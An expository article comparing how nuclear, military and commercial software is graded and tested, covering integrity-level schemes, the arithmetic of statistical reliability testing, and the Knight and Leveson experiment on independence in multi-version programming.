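# Software quality assurance in nuclear and military systems, compared with commercial testing, and its lessons for AI

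## Three kinds of software, and how the stakes set the amount of checking

Software quality assurance is the work of making a program do what it should and checking whether it does. It includes writing down what the program is for, designing and coding it, reviewing the code, testing it and deciding whether it is good enough to use. Programs get very different amounts of this work. A company can sell a phone app after whatever testing it thinks worthwhile. For a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor, regulators examine the work from the first list of requirements to the on-site tests, and they can refuse to approve the program.

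AI developers now have to decide how much checking a program needs before people rely on it, a question older fields have argued over for decades. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), nuclear safety bodies from nine countries wrote that their common positions "remain applicable" when a plant uses machine learning. Whether the methods behind those positions work on an AI model is a separate question, and judging it requires knowing what the methods are and why anyone pays for them.

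### Three programs

A reactor trip computer reads sensors that measure, for instance, the pressure and temperature of the water around the reactor core. If the readings cross a fixed limit, the computer sends a signal that lets the control rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. Engineers call this a trip. The trip computer is part of the reactor protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and shuts the reactor down. According to *Software Reliability and Safety in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems* (Lawrence, 1993), a report for the US nuclear regulator, any reactor has at least two computer systems, one for day-to-day operation and one for protection.

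The military example is the flight-control program of a fly-by-wire fighter. The pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to the program, which calculates many times a second how far each control surface on the wings and tail should move. No cable or rod connects the stick to these surfaces. Many fighters are aerodynamically unstable by design, so their pilots could not hold them straight without the program.

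A food-ordering app is an example of commercial software. It shows a menu, charges a card and sends the order to a restaurant. When it crashes, a customer eats late and complains, and the company releases a fix.

### The basic terms, on one small defect

Suppose the trip computer must shut the reactor down when at least two of three pressure sensors read above the limit, but a programmer has written the code so that a dead sensor counts as a reading of zero. This is a fault, or a defect in the software. It has no effect for years, until a technician takes one sensor out for maintenance, another breaks, and the pressure rises. Only one sensor reads above the limit, so the computer doesn't shut the reactor down. This is a failure, which is wrong behaviour that occurs when some input reaches the fault. Lawrence adds a step between fault and failure, the wrong internal state that the fault produces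 (here, two false zeros in memory), and notes that a fault may cause a failure within nanoseconds or never, as when the faulty code doesn't run.

If the computer shuts down a healthy reactor, the plant loses some electricity sales, but if it fails to act in an emergency, people may die. Lawrence therefore separates reliability, which covers failures of every kind, from safety, which covers only catastrophic ones. For a protection system, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not act when needed. A value of 10⁻³ means that, on average, it fails to act once in every thousand demands.

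Verification is checking that each product of development (a design, a piece of code) correctly carries out what the previous step required. If the design requires a dead sensor to count as a vote to trip and the code doesn't do this, a reviewer who compares the two will find the fault. But if nobody thought about dead sensors and the design doesn't mention them, the code can match the design and verification will find nothing. Only validation, checking that the finished system does what its users and surroundings need, might expose the problem. *Verification and Validation Guidelines for High Integrity Systems* (Hecht, Hecht and colleagues, 1994) describes validation as the last barrier before a faulty system goes into operation, and warns that it depends on complete and correct requirements. It also reports that in one environment the leading cause of failure was software that could not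 cope with several rare conditions occurring close together, much like the two missing sensors above. Independent verification and validation means the same checks done by people who did not build the software and do not answer to those who did.

Several techniques could have caught the dead-sensor fault. Static analysis examines program code without running it, and a good tool might flag the path on which a missing value turns into a zero. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification. It covers every possible input, but it can miss faults that the specification doesn't rule out. In statistical testing, engineers run randomly chosen cases that resemble real use, so that the results support a stated reliability. To choose the cases, they need an operational profile, which is a record or estimate of how often each kind of input occurs. The next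 section calculates how much reliability such tests can demonstrate.

Engineers can also assume that some fault will go undetected and use diversity, which means giving one job to differently built systems so that a single fault does not disable them all. The regulators give the example of a reactor that trips on high pressure and also on high temperature. The dead-sensor fault would disable the pressure logic but not the temperature logic. The developer then gathers the evidence into a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use (nuclear regulators often write "safety demonstration"). The food app's owner has a cheaper method, staged release, which means giving the new version to a few users first and widening the release if nothing goes wrong.

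### Why high stakes call for more checking

The obvious reason to check some software more thoroughly is that its failure could kill more people. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), risk combines how often a harm occurs with how bad it is, so a reactor accident can be a serious risk even if it is very unlikely. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below what society will tolerate, and that threshold varies with time and use. The Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would, and the same aircraft faces a different standard in military service than in commercial service. The standard for jet airliners is now very high. Their fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, which means a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The National Academies report also cautions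 that stricter standards are not always better, since a society that tolerates too little risk gives up innovation.

It also matters whether a fix can wait until after a failure. If the food app overcharges a customer, the company refunds the money and sends out a patch. A patch for the trip computer comes too late if the core has already melted, as does a patch for a flight-control program after a crash.

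The three kinds of software also differ in how quickly use reveals their faults. Thousands of people press the app's order button in the first hour after a release, so a fault in it shows up almost at once. A trip computer may wait years for a real emergency, and years without a visible problem are only weak evidence that it would work in one. Flight control software runs throughout every flight, so experience with it does accumulate, but discovering a serious fault may mean losing an aircraft and its pilot. A reactor operator can't acceptably rely on failures in use to find the remaining faults, as a commercial firm can.

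The operator also cannot rely on statistics from similar programs. The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, states that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on historical data. A pump maker can estimate a failure rate by counting broken pumps, but most software is written for one application, and its faults are design mistakes, which do not develop through wear as faults in bearings do.

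For these reasons, more of the checking happens before the software is used, and it includes more than testing. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software considers it widely accepted that tests of the finished code alone are not enough to judge such software. It wants evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the competence of the people who did the work.

Hecht and colleagues concluded that verification and validation have no natural end point. People choose the tasks for a critical program from experience or personal judgement, or stop where the budget runs out. The researchers looked for general data linking a method, or the money spent on it, to the reliability of the finished program, and found none that were useful. Their study dates from 1994, but it explains why each grading scheme is an agreement among experts about how much work a given level of harm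 deserves. Without such a scheme, every project would have to argue from scratch about how much checking to do.

### Nuclear classes

Designers of a nuclear plant grade its software in two steps. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61226, they first sort the plant's functions into categories by importance to safety. They then assign each electronic system to a class based on the functions it performs. The class determines the criteria for the system's design, including reliability, ability to survive an earthquake, and quality assurance, according to the IEC's (2020) summary of the standard. The IAEA's *Safety Classification of Structures, Systems and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* (2014) applies the same idea to pumps, pipes and everything else in the plant.

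The regulators' task force matches the categories to classes and software standards as follows.

| Function category (IEC 61226) | System class (IAEA) | Software standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | Safety system | IEC 60880 |
| B | Safety-related system | IEC 62138, chapter 6 |
| C | Safety-related system | IEC 62138, chapter 5 |
| Not important to safety | Not important to safety | None |

Safety systems shut the reactor down, remove the heat the core keeps producing after shutdown, or limit the consequences of accidents the plant's designers planned for. In this scheme, "safety-related" describes systems that matter to safety but are not part of a safety system. The US military standard uses the same term for hazards whose worst outcome is a minor injury or a modest loss.

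Lower-grade software could undermine the trip computer's grade by feeding the computer bad data. The task force therefore requires a laptop that loads new pressure limits into the trip computer to have at least the same class, unless a different method independently checks the data or the operator can show that the laptop cannot corrupt anything.

A system in a lower class must still perform its function, but its developers may, for example, use a less independent verification team, write less documentation, or do less tracing of each safety function through the specifications. Even the top class allows some flexibility. The task force gives the example of radiation detectors that serve as a last resort for noticing a coolant leak the protection system has missed. If the plant's risk analysis allows such a detector to fail between one time in ten and one time in a hundred, its makers can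 skip certain requirements of IEC 60880.

The fourth edition of IEC 61226, published in April 2020, is current, as is the IAEA guide of 2014. The British regulator reissued its guidance, ONR's *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (2025), and the next review is due in 2028. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025) may lead to a larger change, because it is a proposal to rewrite the 2016 design requirements on which the classes are based. Countries apply different standards. Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom list IEC 60880 among their reference standards for safety systems, South Korea lists only standards from the American engineering institute IEEE, and several regulators leave the choice to the plant's operator, who has to justify it.

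### Integrity levels with numbers

An integrity level is a grade based on the harm that a software failure could do, and it determines how strictly developers must check the software. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety equipment, defines its safety integrity levels (SILs) numerically. Work on the standard began in the mid-1980s. The IEC intended each industry to base its own rules on it, and carmakers and railways have since done so. The task force and the National Academies both cite the 2010 second edition.

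| Level | Probability of failure on demand, for a function rarely called on | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column suits a trip computer, and the right-hand column suits a system such as flight control. In continuous use, SIL 4 allows at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11,400 years of running. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire controls as examples, though aircraft makers use their own scheme.

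These figures apply to the whole safety function, including the sensor, the computer, the software and the valve or rod at the end. Nobody is expected to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for software alone. Developers use the assigned level to look up techniques in the software part of the standard, where the recommendations grow stronger as the level rises. A SIL 3 label on a program therefore means that its developers followed the practices for SIL 3, which is indirect evidence about how often the program will fail.

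Hecht and colleagues pointed out that grading by numerical risk lets designers compare the benefit of improving one layer of protection with that of adding another, and lets them revise the requirements later using failure records from real use.

### Severity and control in the US military

Under MIL-STD-882E, the program office assesses software risk by combining how bad an accident could be with how much control the software has, rather than with how likely the accident is.

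Severity has four categories. Catastrophic covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A fighter crash is catastrophic even if the pilot ejects unhurt, because of the financial loss. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal covers harm on the scale of a lost working day, and negligible covers anything less severe.

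Software is placed in one of five categories according to its control. Autonomous software commands dangerous hardware, and no person or device has a chance to intervene. Semi-autonomous software either leaves time for an independent safeguard to act or displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately. With redundant software, a person or another device must complete the command, and several independent protections back up the software. Influential software only gives an operator information, and no accident follows if the operator does nothing. Software in the last category has no effect on safety. A matrix then gives the software criticality index.

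| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 1 requires the most work, including analysis of the code itself. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. The fighter's flight-control program fairly clearly belongs at index 1, since a crash is catastrophic and the pilot cannot fly without the program.

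The standard covers accidents, which it defines as unintentional, such as a missile exploding on the wing. A failure to launch is not an accident in this sense, and other tests check for that fault.

The 2012 text remains in force, as amended by Change 1, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A Department of the Air Force (2026) instruction for its Arnold test centre, dated 1 May, applies the amended version but adapts the software matrix. It relabels the control categories as A to E and treats "serious" software risk as "high". A successor to the standard is under discussion. Pentagon slides from 2024, hosted by the defence-industry association NDIA, list 62 gaps in the standard and outline a revision F that the Air Force would prepare in stages.

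### Avionics levels

Civil aviation has the scheme whose consequences are easiest to count. The American aviation-standards body RTCA issued DO-178C in 2011, and the National Academies cite it as the sector's current standard. It has five levels, and software is assigned to one based on the worst effect its failure could have, as determined by a safety assessment of the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Of these, with independence |
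|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the code complies with the design. "With independence" means that someone other than the item's author did the check, which is a weaker requirement than bringing in an outside organisation. The table shows what regulators think high stakes require. Going from Level C to Level A adds only nine objectives, but it multiplies by six the number that a second person must confirm. Level A also requires more detailed testing, in which testers have to show that each condition inside a decision in the code can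 change the decision's outcome by itself.

### One shutdown function in all four schemes

Take the high-pressure trip again, and imagine that it had to pass under each scheme. The food app appears alongside for comparison.

| Scheme | Grade of the trip function | Work that follows | Food-ordering app |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61226 | Category A, in a safety system | Every mandatory clause of IEC 60880, under a plan settled with the regulator at the start | Not important to safety |
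| IEC 61508 | SIL 3, if the plant's analysis sets a target between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | The techniques recommended for SIL 3 | No safety function, so no level |
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic and autonomous: index 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests | Index 5 |
| DO-178C | Level A, by analogy with the loss of an aircraft | 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence | Level E |

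All the schemes put this function at or near the top, but they differ in how they treat a plant that also has a second, differently built way of stopping the reactor. In the military matrix, enough independent protection moves the software from category 1 to category 3, the index goes from 1 to the less demanding 2, and code analysis is no longer compulsory. Under IEC 61508, the second system can provide part of the risk reduction, so the target for the first might fall to SIL 2. The nuclear regulators are more cautious. They accept that a back-up may reasonably count when the requirements for a safety system are set, but they keep the trip function in category A and want great care taken before anyone relaxes the defences against a single cause disabling several channels together. Their caution seems right to the extent that the back-up's independence is unproven.

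### Software without a grade

The food app gets the bottom grade or none, because it cannot cause the kinds of harm that the schemes are meant to prevent. Most commercial software is in the same position. No outside body classifies it and no table sets the required amount of testing, so the firm decides how much to test by comparing the cost of another week of testing with what the remaining faults might cost.

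"Commercial" is only a rough name for this group. Airliners, cars, trains and radiation therapy machines are commercial products too, and their software is subject to safety standards. They differ from the food app in the harm they can do.

A plant may also want to reuse ungraded software, such as an existing operating system or a library of mathematical routines, in a graded system. The task force reports that the behaviour of such software is often not clearly specified and that evidence of how it was developed is often missing. A good record elsewhere is only limited evidence, because the new use may have a different operational profile and run parts of the program in sequences that have never been run before. For a safety system, the operator must analyse reused code in the same way as new code, reconstructing its specification from the program if necessary. The task force expects this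 to be harder in many cases than justifying new software.

### Where grading breaks

Every scheme starts with people imagining what could go wrong. If they miss something, the software gets too low a grade and so skips the checks that might have revealed the mistake. Under MIL-STD-882E, a program that safety engineers judge to be "Not Safety" needs no further safety analysis. At the Arnold test centre, a one-sentence statement that the software has no safety impact is enough. The centre's staff review high-risk hazards every year and low-risk ones every three years, unless the system changes first, so a hazard wrongly rated as low-risk can go three years without another review.

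The standards offer some protection. Because software failures are hard to predict, the nuclear task force wants analysts to grade software mainly by the possible consequences of a malfunction. It recommends basing this analysis on the requirements, so that the regulator and operator can agree on the grade before anyone writes code. Similarly, the military standard says that when an old function becomes part of a larger network of systems, engineers should reassess how much control the software now has. Both precautions depend on someone noticing that the software's surroundings have changed.

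Grades also depend on assumptions about people. In the MIL-STD-882E software matrix, software whose commands an operator must confirm usually gets a less demanding index than software that acts alone, which is justified only if the operator reliably catches errors. The Department of the Air Force instruction puts the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between one in a thousand and one in ten. When a major safeguard depends on a person, the instruction therefore does not allow analysts to rate the accident as less likely than "occasional", the third of the standard's five steps from frequent to improbable. The software matrix has no such limit, so an optimistic view of the operator can reduce the checking required for the same program.

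Finally, the strict regimes cover only part of the software that nuclear and military organizations use. The task force wrote nearly all of its common positions for safety systems only, and covered the lower classes in two of 26 chapters. A nuclear operator also uses software for maintenance records, document archives and payroll, and an air force uses it to run warehouses. Much of that software has a low grade or none, and its owners check it about as thoroughly as an ordinary business would.

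## What testing can prove, and why protection systems are duplicated

A SIL 3 label is only indirect evidence that a trip function fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Engineers can check this more directly by running the finished program through many realistic emergencies and counting the failures. But the number of runs needed grows so fast with the required reliability that engineers who want a very reliable shutdown tend to build two different systems rather than test one for longer.

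### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time it faces an emergency, and one test has no effect on the next. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p, and N tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If it fails in one emergency out of a hundred on average, it still has a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests, so a hundred passes are weak evidence that it fails less often than that. Its chance of passing five hundred is below 1%, so after five hundred passes in a row it is reasonable to conclude that the failure rate is lower than one in a hundred.

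To support a claim that p is below some value, testers choose N so that a program exactly at that value would have only a small chance, a, of passing every test:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ a

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, gives

N ≈ ln(1/a) / p

The confidence in the claim is 1 − a. For 99% confidence, a is 0.01 and ln(1/a) is about 4.6, so testers need roughly 4.6/p tests without a failure. For 95% they need about 3/p. The derivation does not depend on how the program works inside, so it applies to a trip computer, a food app or an AI model, provided that its assumptions hold.

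EDF Energy used this method when it replaced an obsolete data processing system at Dungeness B, a British nuclear power station. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) reports that the aim was to show that the more critical parts of the new software would fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. The software passed 395 statistical tests with no failures. A program that failed on average once in a hundred demands would have about a 1.9% chance (0.99³⁹⁵) of passing all 395, so the reported confidence was "at least 98%". At 99% confidence, the same tests would support only a weaker claim of one failure in 86 demands.

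A confidence of 98% means that a program worse than the claim would fail the test at least 98% of the time. It does not mean that the program works 98% of the time or, strictly, that the claim has a 98% chance of being true. Calculating the probability that the claim is true requires Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about p and updates it with the test results. The choice of method hardly changes the number of tests needed. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated that a claim of one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes 4,603 tests without a failure by the classical method, and 4,602 by the Bayesian one if the assessor starts by treating every value of p as equally likely.

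| Claimed limit on failures | Clean tests for 95% confidence | For 98% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 299 | 390 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,911 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 39,119 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 3.9 million | 4.6 million |

Raising confidence in a claim takes fairly few extra tests, but a claim ten times stronger always takes ten times as many. Nuclear operators do plan tests to support a claim of one failure in 10,000. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, a case study of the university's own research, reports that EDF proposed to run 50,000 tests on the final protection software for Hinkley Point C, EDF's new station in south-west England. The case study also describes a trial on control software for a turret, in which statistical tests found every fault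 that standard techniques had found, and some they had missed.

Whether one in a million is practical depends on how long each test takes. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test rig at Britain's defence laboratory that ran 320 cases a second on one processor core, spending most of the time checking the answers. At that speed, 4.6 million tests take four hours. If a program's input is only three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags, a 32-core computer can try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs within a day, so no statistics are needed. A reactor trip test is slower because the simulated pressure has to climb as it would in a real accident. If each test took ten minutes, one rig would need 320 days for 46,050 tests and 88 years for 4.6 million.

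Ashmore also gave a reason to estimate software's failure rate, even roughly. Analysts who add up the risks of a whole system often enter an absurdly low rate for the software, such as 10⁻³¹, because they have nothing better. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵. With the absurdly low rate for the program, the third component looks like the main problem. But if the program and the mechanical part each fail at a rate of 10⁻², they fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence). That is ten times the third component's rate, so engineers who concentrated on the third component would have spent their effort on the wrong part.

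### Where testing runs out

Flight-control software has to meet a much harder target. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a test would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years. One failure is also too few to distinguish a good system from one ten times worse. Butler and Finelli thought three were necessary, which would take the 10,000 copies 342 years. The zero-failure formula doesn't shorten the test, since it requires 4.6 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure for 99% confidence.

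Developers usually repair faults as they find them during testing, so failures become rarer. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it to estimate the final version's failure rate, so that nobody has to test that version from scratch. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the results lay close to a straight line, with each repair cutting the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value.

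For a computer that handles ten inputs a second, the flight target is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. If the straight line continues that far, the program reaches the target after 23 repairs. But testers must find the 23rd fault before they can repair it, and it causes a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even a growth model that is exactly right saves too little time, because nearly all the time is spent waiting for the last few faults to appear.

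The testing time depends on how often the program receives an input. Butler and Finelli kept the same target and the same tenth of a second per test, and changed only the input rate. At ten inputs a second, the expected test lasts 1.14 million years. At one input an hour it lasts 32 years, and at one a month it lasts 16 days. They warned that these figures understate the testing time for slow systems, which usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

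A trip function benefits from this more than almost any other software, because real emergencies are rare. That rarity limits the evidence engineers can get from service, but it also means that each simulated emergency represents a long period of operation. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year, each test represents a year of service, and 46,050 tests without a failure represent 46,050 years. Flight-control software runs continuously, so an hour of real-time testing represents only an hour of flight. Testers would need 46,050 years of flying to show, with the same confidence, that it fails no more than once in 10,000 years.

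### When the arithmetic holds

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists the usual assumptions behind statistical testing. The tests must reflect real operating conditions and be independent of each other, and the testers must be able to detect any failure that occurs. The program must also stay unchanged, because the result applies only to the version that passed.

Matching real conditions is difficult for a reactor because serious accidents are too rare to provide thousands of recorded test cases. Engineers instead generate the cases with plant simulation software, in which pressures and temperatures have to change as they would in a real emergency. The task force points out that someone has to validate the simulator too. If it contains an error, the trip computer could pass 50,000 tests on emergencies that would never happen as simulated.

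A close match between the tests and real use may not be enough. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insisted that the mix of inputs must be identical to the one in future use. They gave the example of programs with a hidden maintenance mode, in which a program stops doing its normal job after receiving a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records of successful operation leave out that combination because it isn't part of ordinary use. If the new owner's equipment occasionally produces it, the program will occasionally fail, even though the new inputs match the old ones in every other respect. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but when they switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

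Testers can usually recognise a failed trip, because the signal either arrives in time or doesn't. For a program with many outputs, they need an independent way to work out the right answer for every test, and a mistake in that answer can hide a failure.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, criticized the assumption that p stays constant from one run to the next. Most programs keep data between runs, and that data can affect whether they fail. If a program adds one to a stored counter on every run, and the counter overflows on run 65,536, the program will pass 65,535 tests in a row and then be certain to fail. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run correctly for 35,040 hours and failed on 29 February 2020. They also rejected treating a million copies running for an hour as equivalent to one copy running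 for a million hours, since short runs can't reveal faults that take days to develop. They consider the standard model "fundamentally flawed" for most software, and think the avionics standard DO-178C is right not to attach failure rates to its levels.

Their objection is strong for flight-control programs and operating systems, which run for a long time and accumulate stored data. It is weaker for a simple trip function, and Daniels and Tudor accepted that the assumption might hold for a safety interlock that stores nothing. Littlewood and Wright defended it for reactors on similar grounds. Demands on a protection system are far apart, and the system plausibly keeps no trace of earlier events after a shutdown and restart. But a real trip computer may well contain a clock or a counter, so engineers have to establish for each design that nothing carries over. Test results mean more when protection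 software is simple and keeps no data between demands, which gives engineers a reason to design it that way.

### After a failed test

The formula assumes no failures. If the trip computer fails on test 1,000, a regulator is unlikely to accept it with a known fault, so the developer repairs the program and somebody has to decide how much more testing it needs. Littlewood and Wright studied this question after it came up in discussions about a real reactor protection system. Separately from the licensing process, the operator had offered to run 5,000 tests to support a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands.

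One answer is to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. This is less strict than it looks, because it ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 1% chance of passing all of 4,603 tests, so if its owner could keep trying, it would eventually pass even if nobody repaired it.

Littlewood and Wright proposed counting all the tests already run, including the failures. For a failure limit of one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, their Bayesian rule requires 4,602 tests in total if there are no failures, 6,635 if there is one, 8,402 if there are two, and 18,778 if there are nine. After a failure, the developer must run the rest of the new total without another one. If the first failure comes on test 1,000, 5,635 tests remain, which is more than the original requirement. If it comes on test 4,602, only 2,033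 remain, because the 4,601 successful tests before it still count.

The rule is based on the assumption that a repair never makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that a repair can introduce a new and worse fault, and that a more cautious rule would have to allow for this. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the developer could show that the earlier results still applied. A developer might be able to show this for a small repair to a simple program. In a large program where one change can affect distant parts, restarting seems safer, although Littlewood and Wright's objection to endless retries still applies.

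### What other evidence can add

Passing tests is also weaker evidence of future reliability than the confidence figure implies. With the Bayesian starting point described above, a program that has passed n tests has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of handling the next m demands without failure. After 4,602 clean tests, it has a 99.1% chance of handling 40 more, which might be all the demands in a reactor's lifetime, but only a 50% chance of handling another 4,603. This drop is tolerable for a trip computer, but not for a program that thousands of aircraft run every day.

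Developers therefore want to add evidence from outside the test, such as how carefully they designed the software or how their earlier products performed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining such evidence raises the reliability a developer can defend, but not to the levels required of flight controls. Even if developers achieved those levels, nobody would know until the product had been used a great deal. Aviation authorities judge software on other grounds instead of requiring a reliability figure, but Littlewood and Strigini thought that this fell far short of the assurance needed.

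Daniels and Tudor replied that the grounds had turned out to be good. They wrote that in nearly 30 years, investigators had not blamed the loss of any airliner in passenger service on software that was developed under DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service at the time. This record is impressive evidence for the method, but it took the "great deal of use" that Littlewood and Strigini said would be necessary, so the people who approved the first of these aircraft did not have it. The record also excludes accidents in which the software correctly implemented faulty requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

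### A second, different program

If testing can't show that a single program fails less than once in a million demands, a designer can use two systems and require less of each. Suppose two shutdown systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, and either can stop the reactor alone. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in a million demands. Testing each system takes 4,603 runs without a failure, or 9,206 for the pair, compared with 4.6 million for a single system that has to meet the one-in-a-million target. The reactor in Littlewood and Wright's example had a fairly modest target of one failure in 1,000 demands because it had several other lines of defence, including a simple secondary system that used no software. Canada's Darlington station has two computerized shutdown systems, and the next section describes how they were licensed.

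Running two copies of the same program protects against a burnt-out chip, but not against a fault in the code, because both copies contain the fault and will fail on the same input. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The usual defence is diversity. The best-known form in software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification. The system can take a majority vote among three versions, but with two it can only detect that they disagree, which is enough if there is a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed, and the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which disconnected and left the crew to use back-up procedures.

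The calculation depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli analyzed a system of three voting versions, each of which runs once a second and fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from zero to 10⁻².

Testing can't establish that very reliable versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, and two versions fail together with probability 10⁻⁷. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would be more than 300 times too optimistic. Experiments can expose dependence between fairly unreliable programs, because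 their joint failures are common enough to count.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran an experiment of this kind, published in 1986. They suspected that programmers working apart would still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. An earlier survey had provided some evidence for this, finding common faults in about half of the European systems that used separately written programs.

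They gave the same specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. All the students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. They used a different set of tests for each program so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

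The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed. Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input.

The 27 programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some inputs, eight failed at once. If programs with the same average failure rate failed independently, eight would fail on the same input less than once in 10¹⁸ tests. Knight and Leveson ran 10⁶ tests and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

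The experiment drew heavy criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had developed N-version programming, and from his former students. They argued that the programs were classroom work and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also thought Knight and Leveson had tested a casual process of their own rather than the real method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as including requirements for diversity, rules that isolate the teams and a protocol for communicating with them. A UCLA study that followed stricter rules had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 its teams removed before acceptance.

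Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the UCLA study had counted faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as many of theirs had. They added that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In a separate experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, researchers had also rejected independence. One of those researchers was John Kelly, who was also one of the critics.

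Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence. Their critics reasonably suggested that a stricter process might produce fewer joint failures, but nobody had data to show that it did. The experiment was limited because the programmers were all students using the same language and specification. Teams with different tools and methods might have had fewer failures in common. On the other hand, the shared specification had been carefully corrected, which made joint failures less likely, because a mistake in it would have misled every team.

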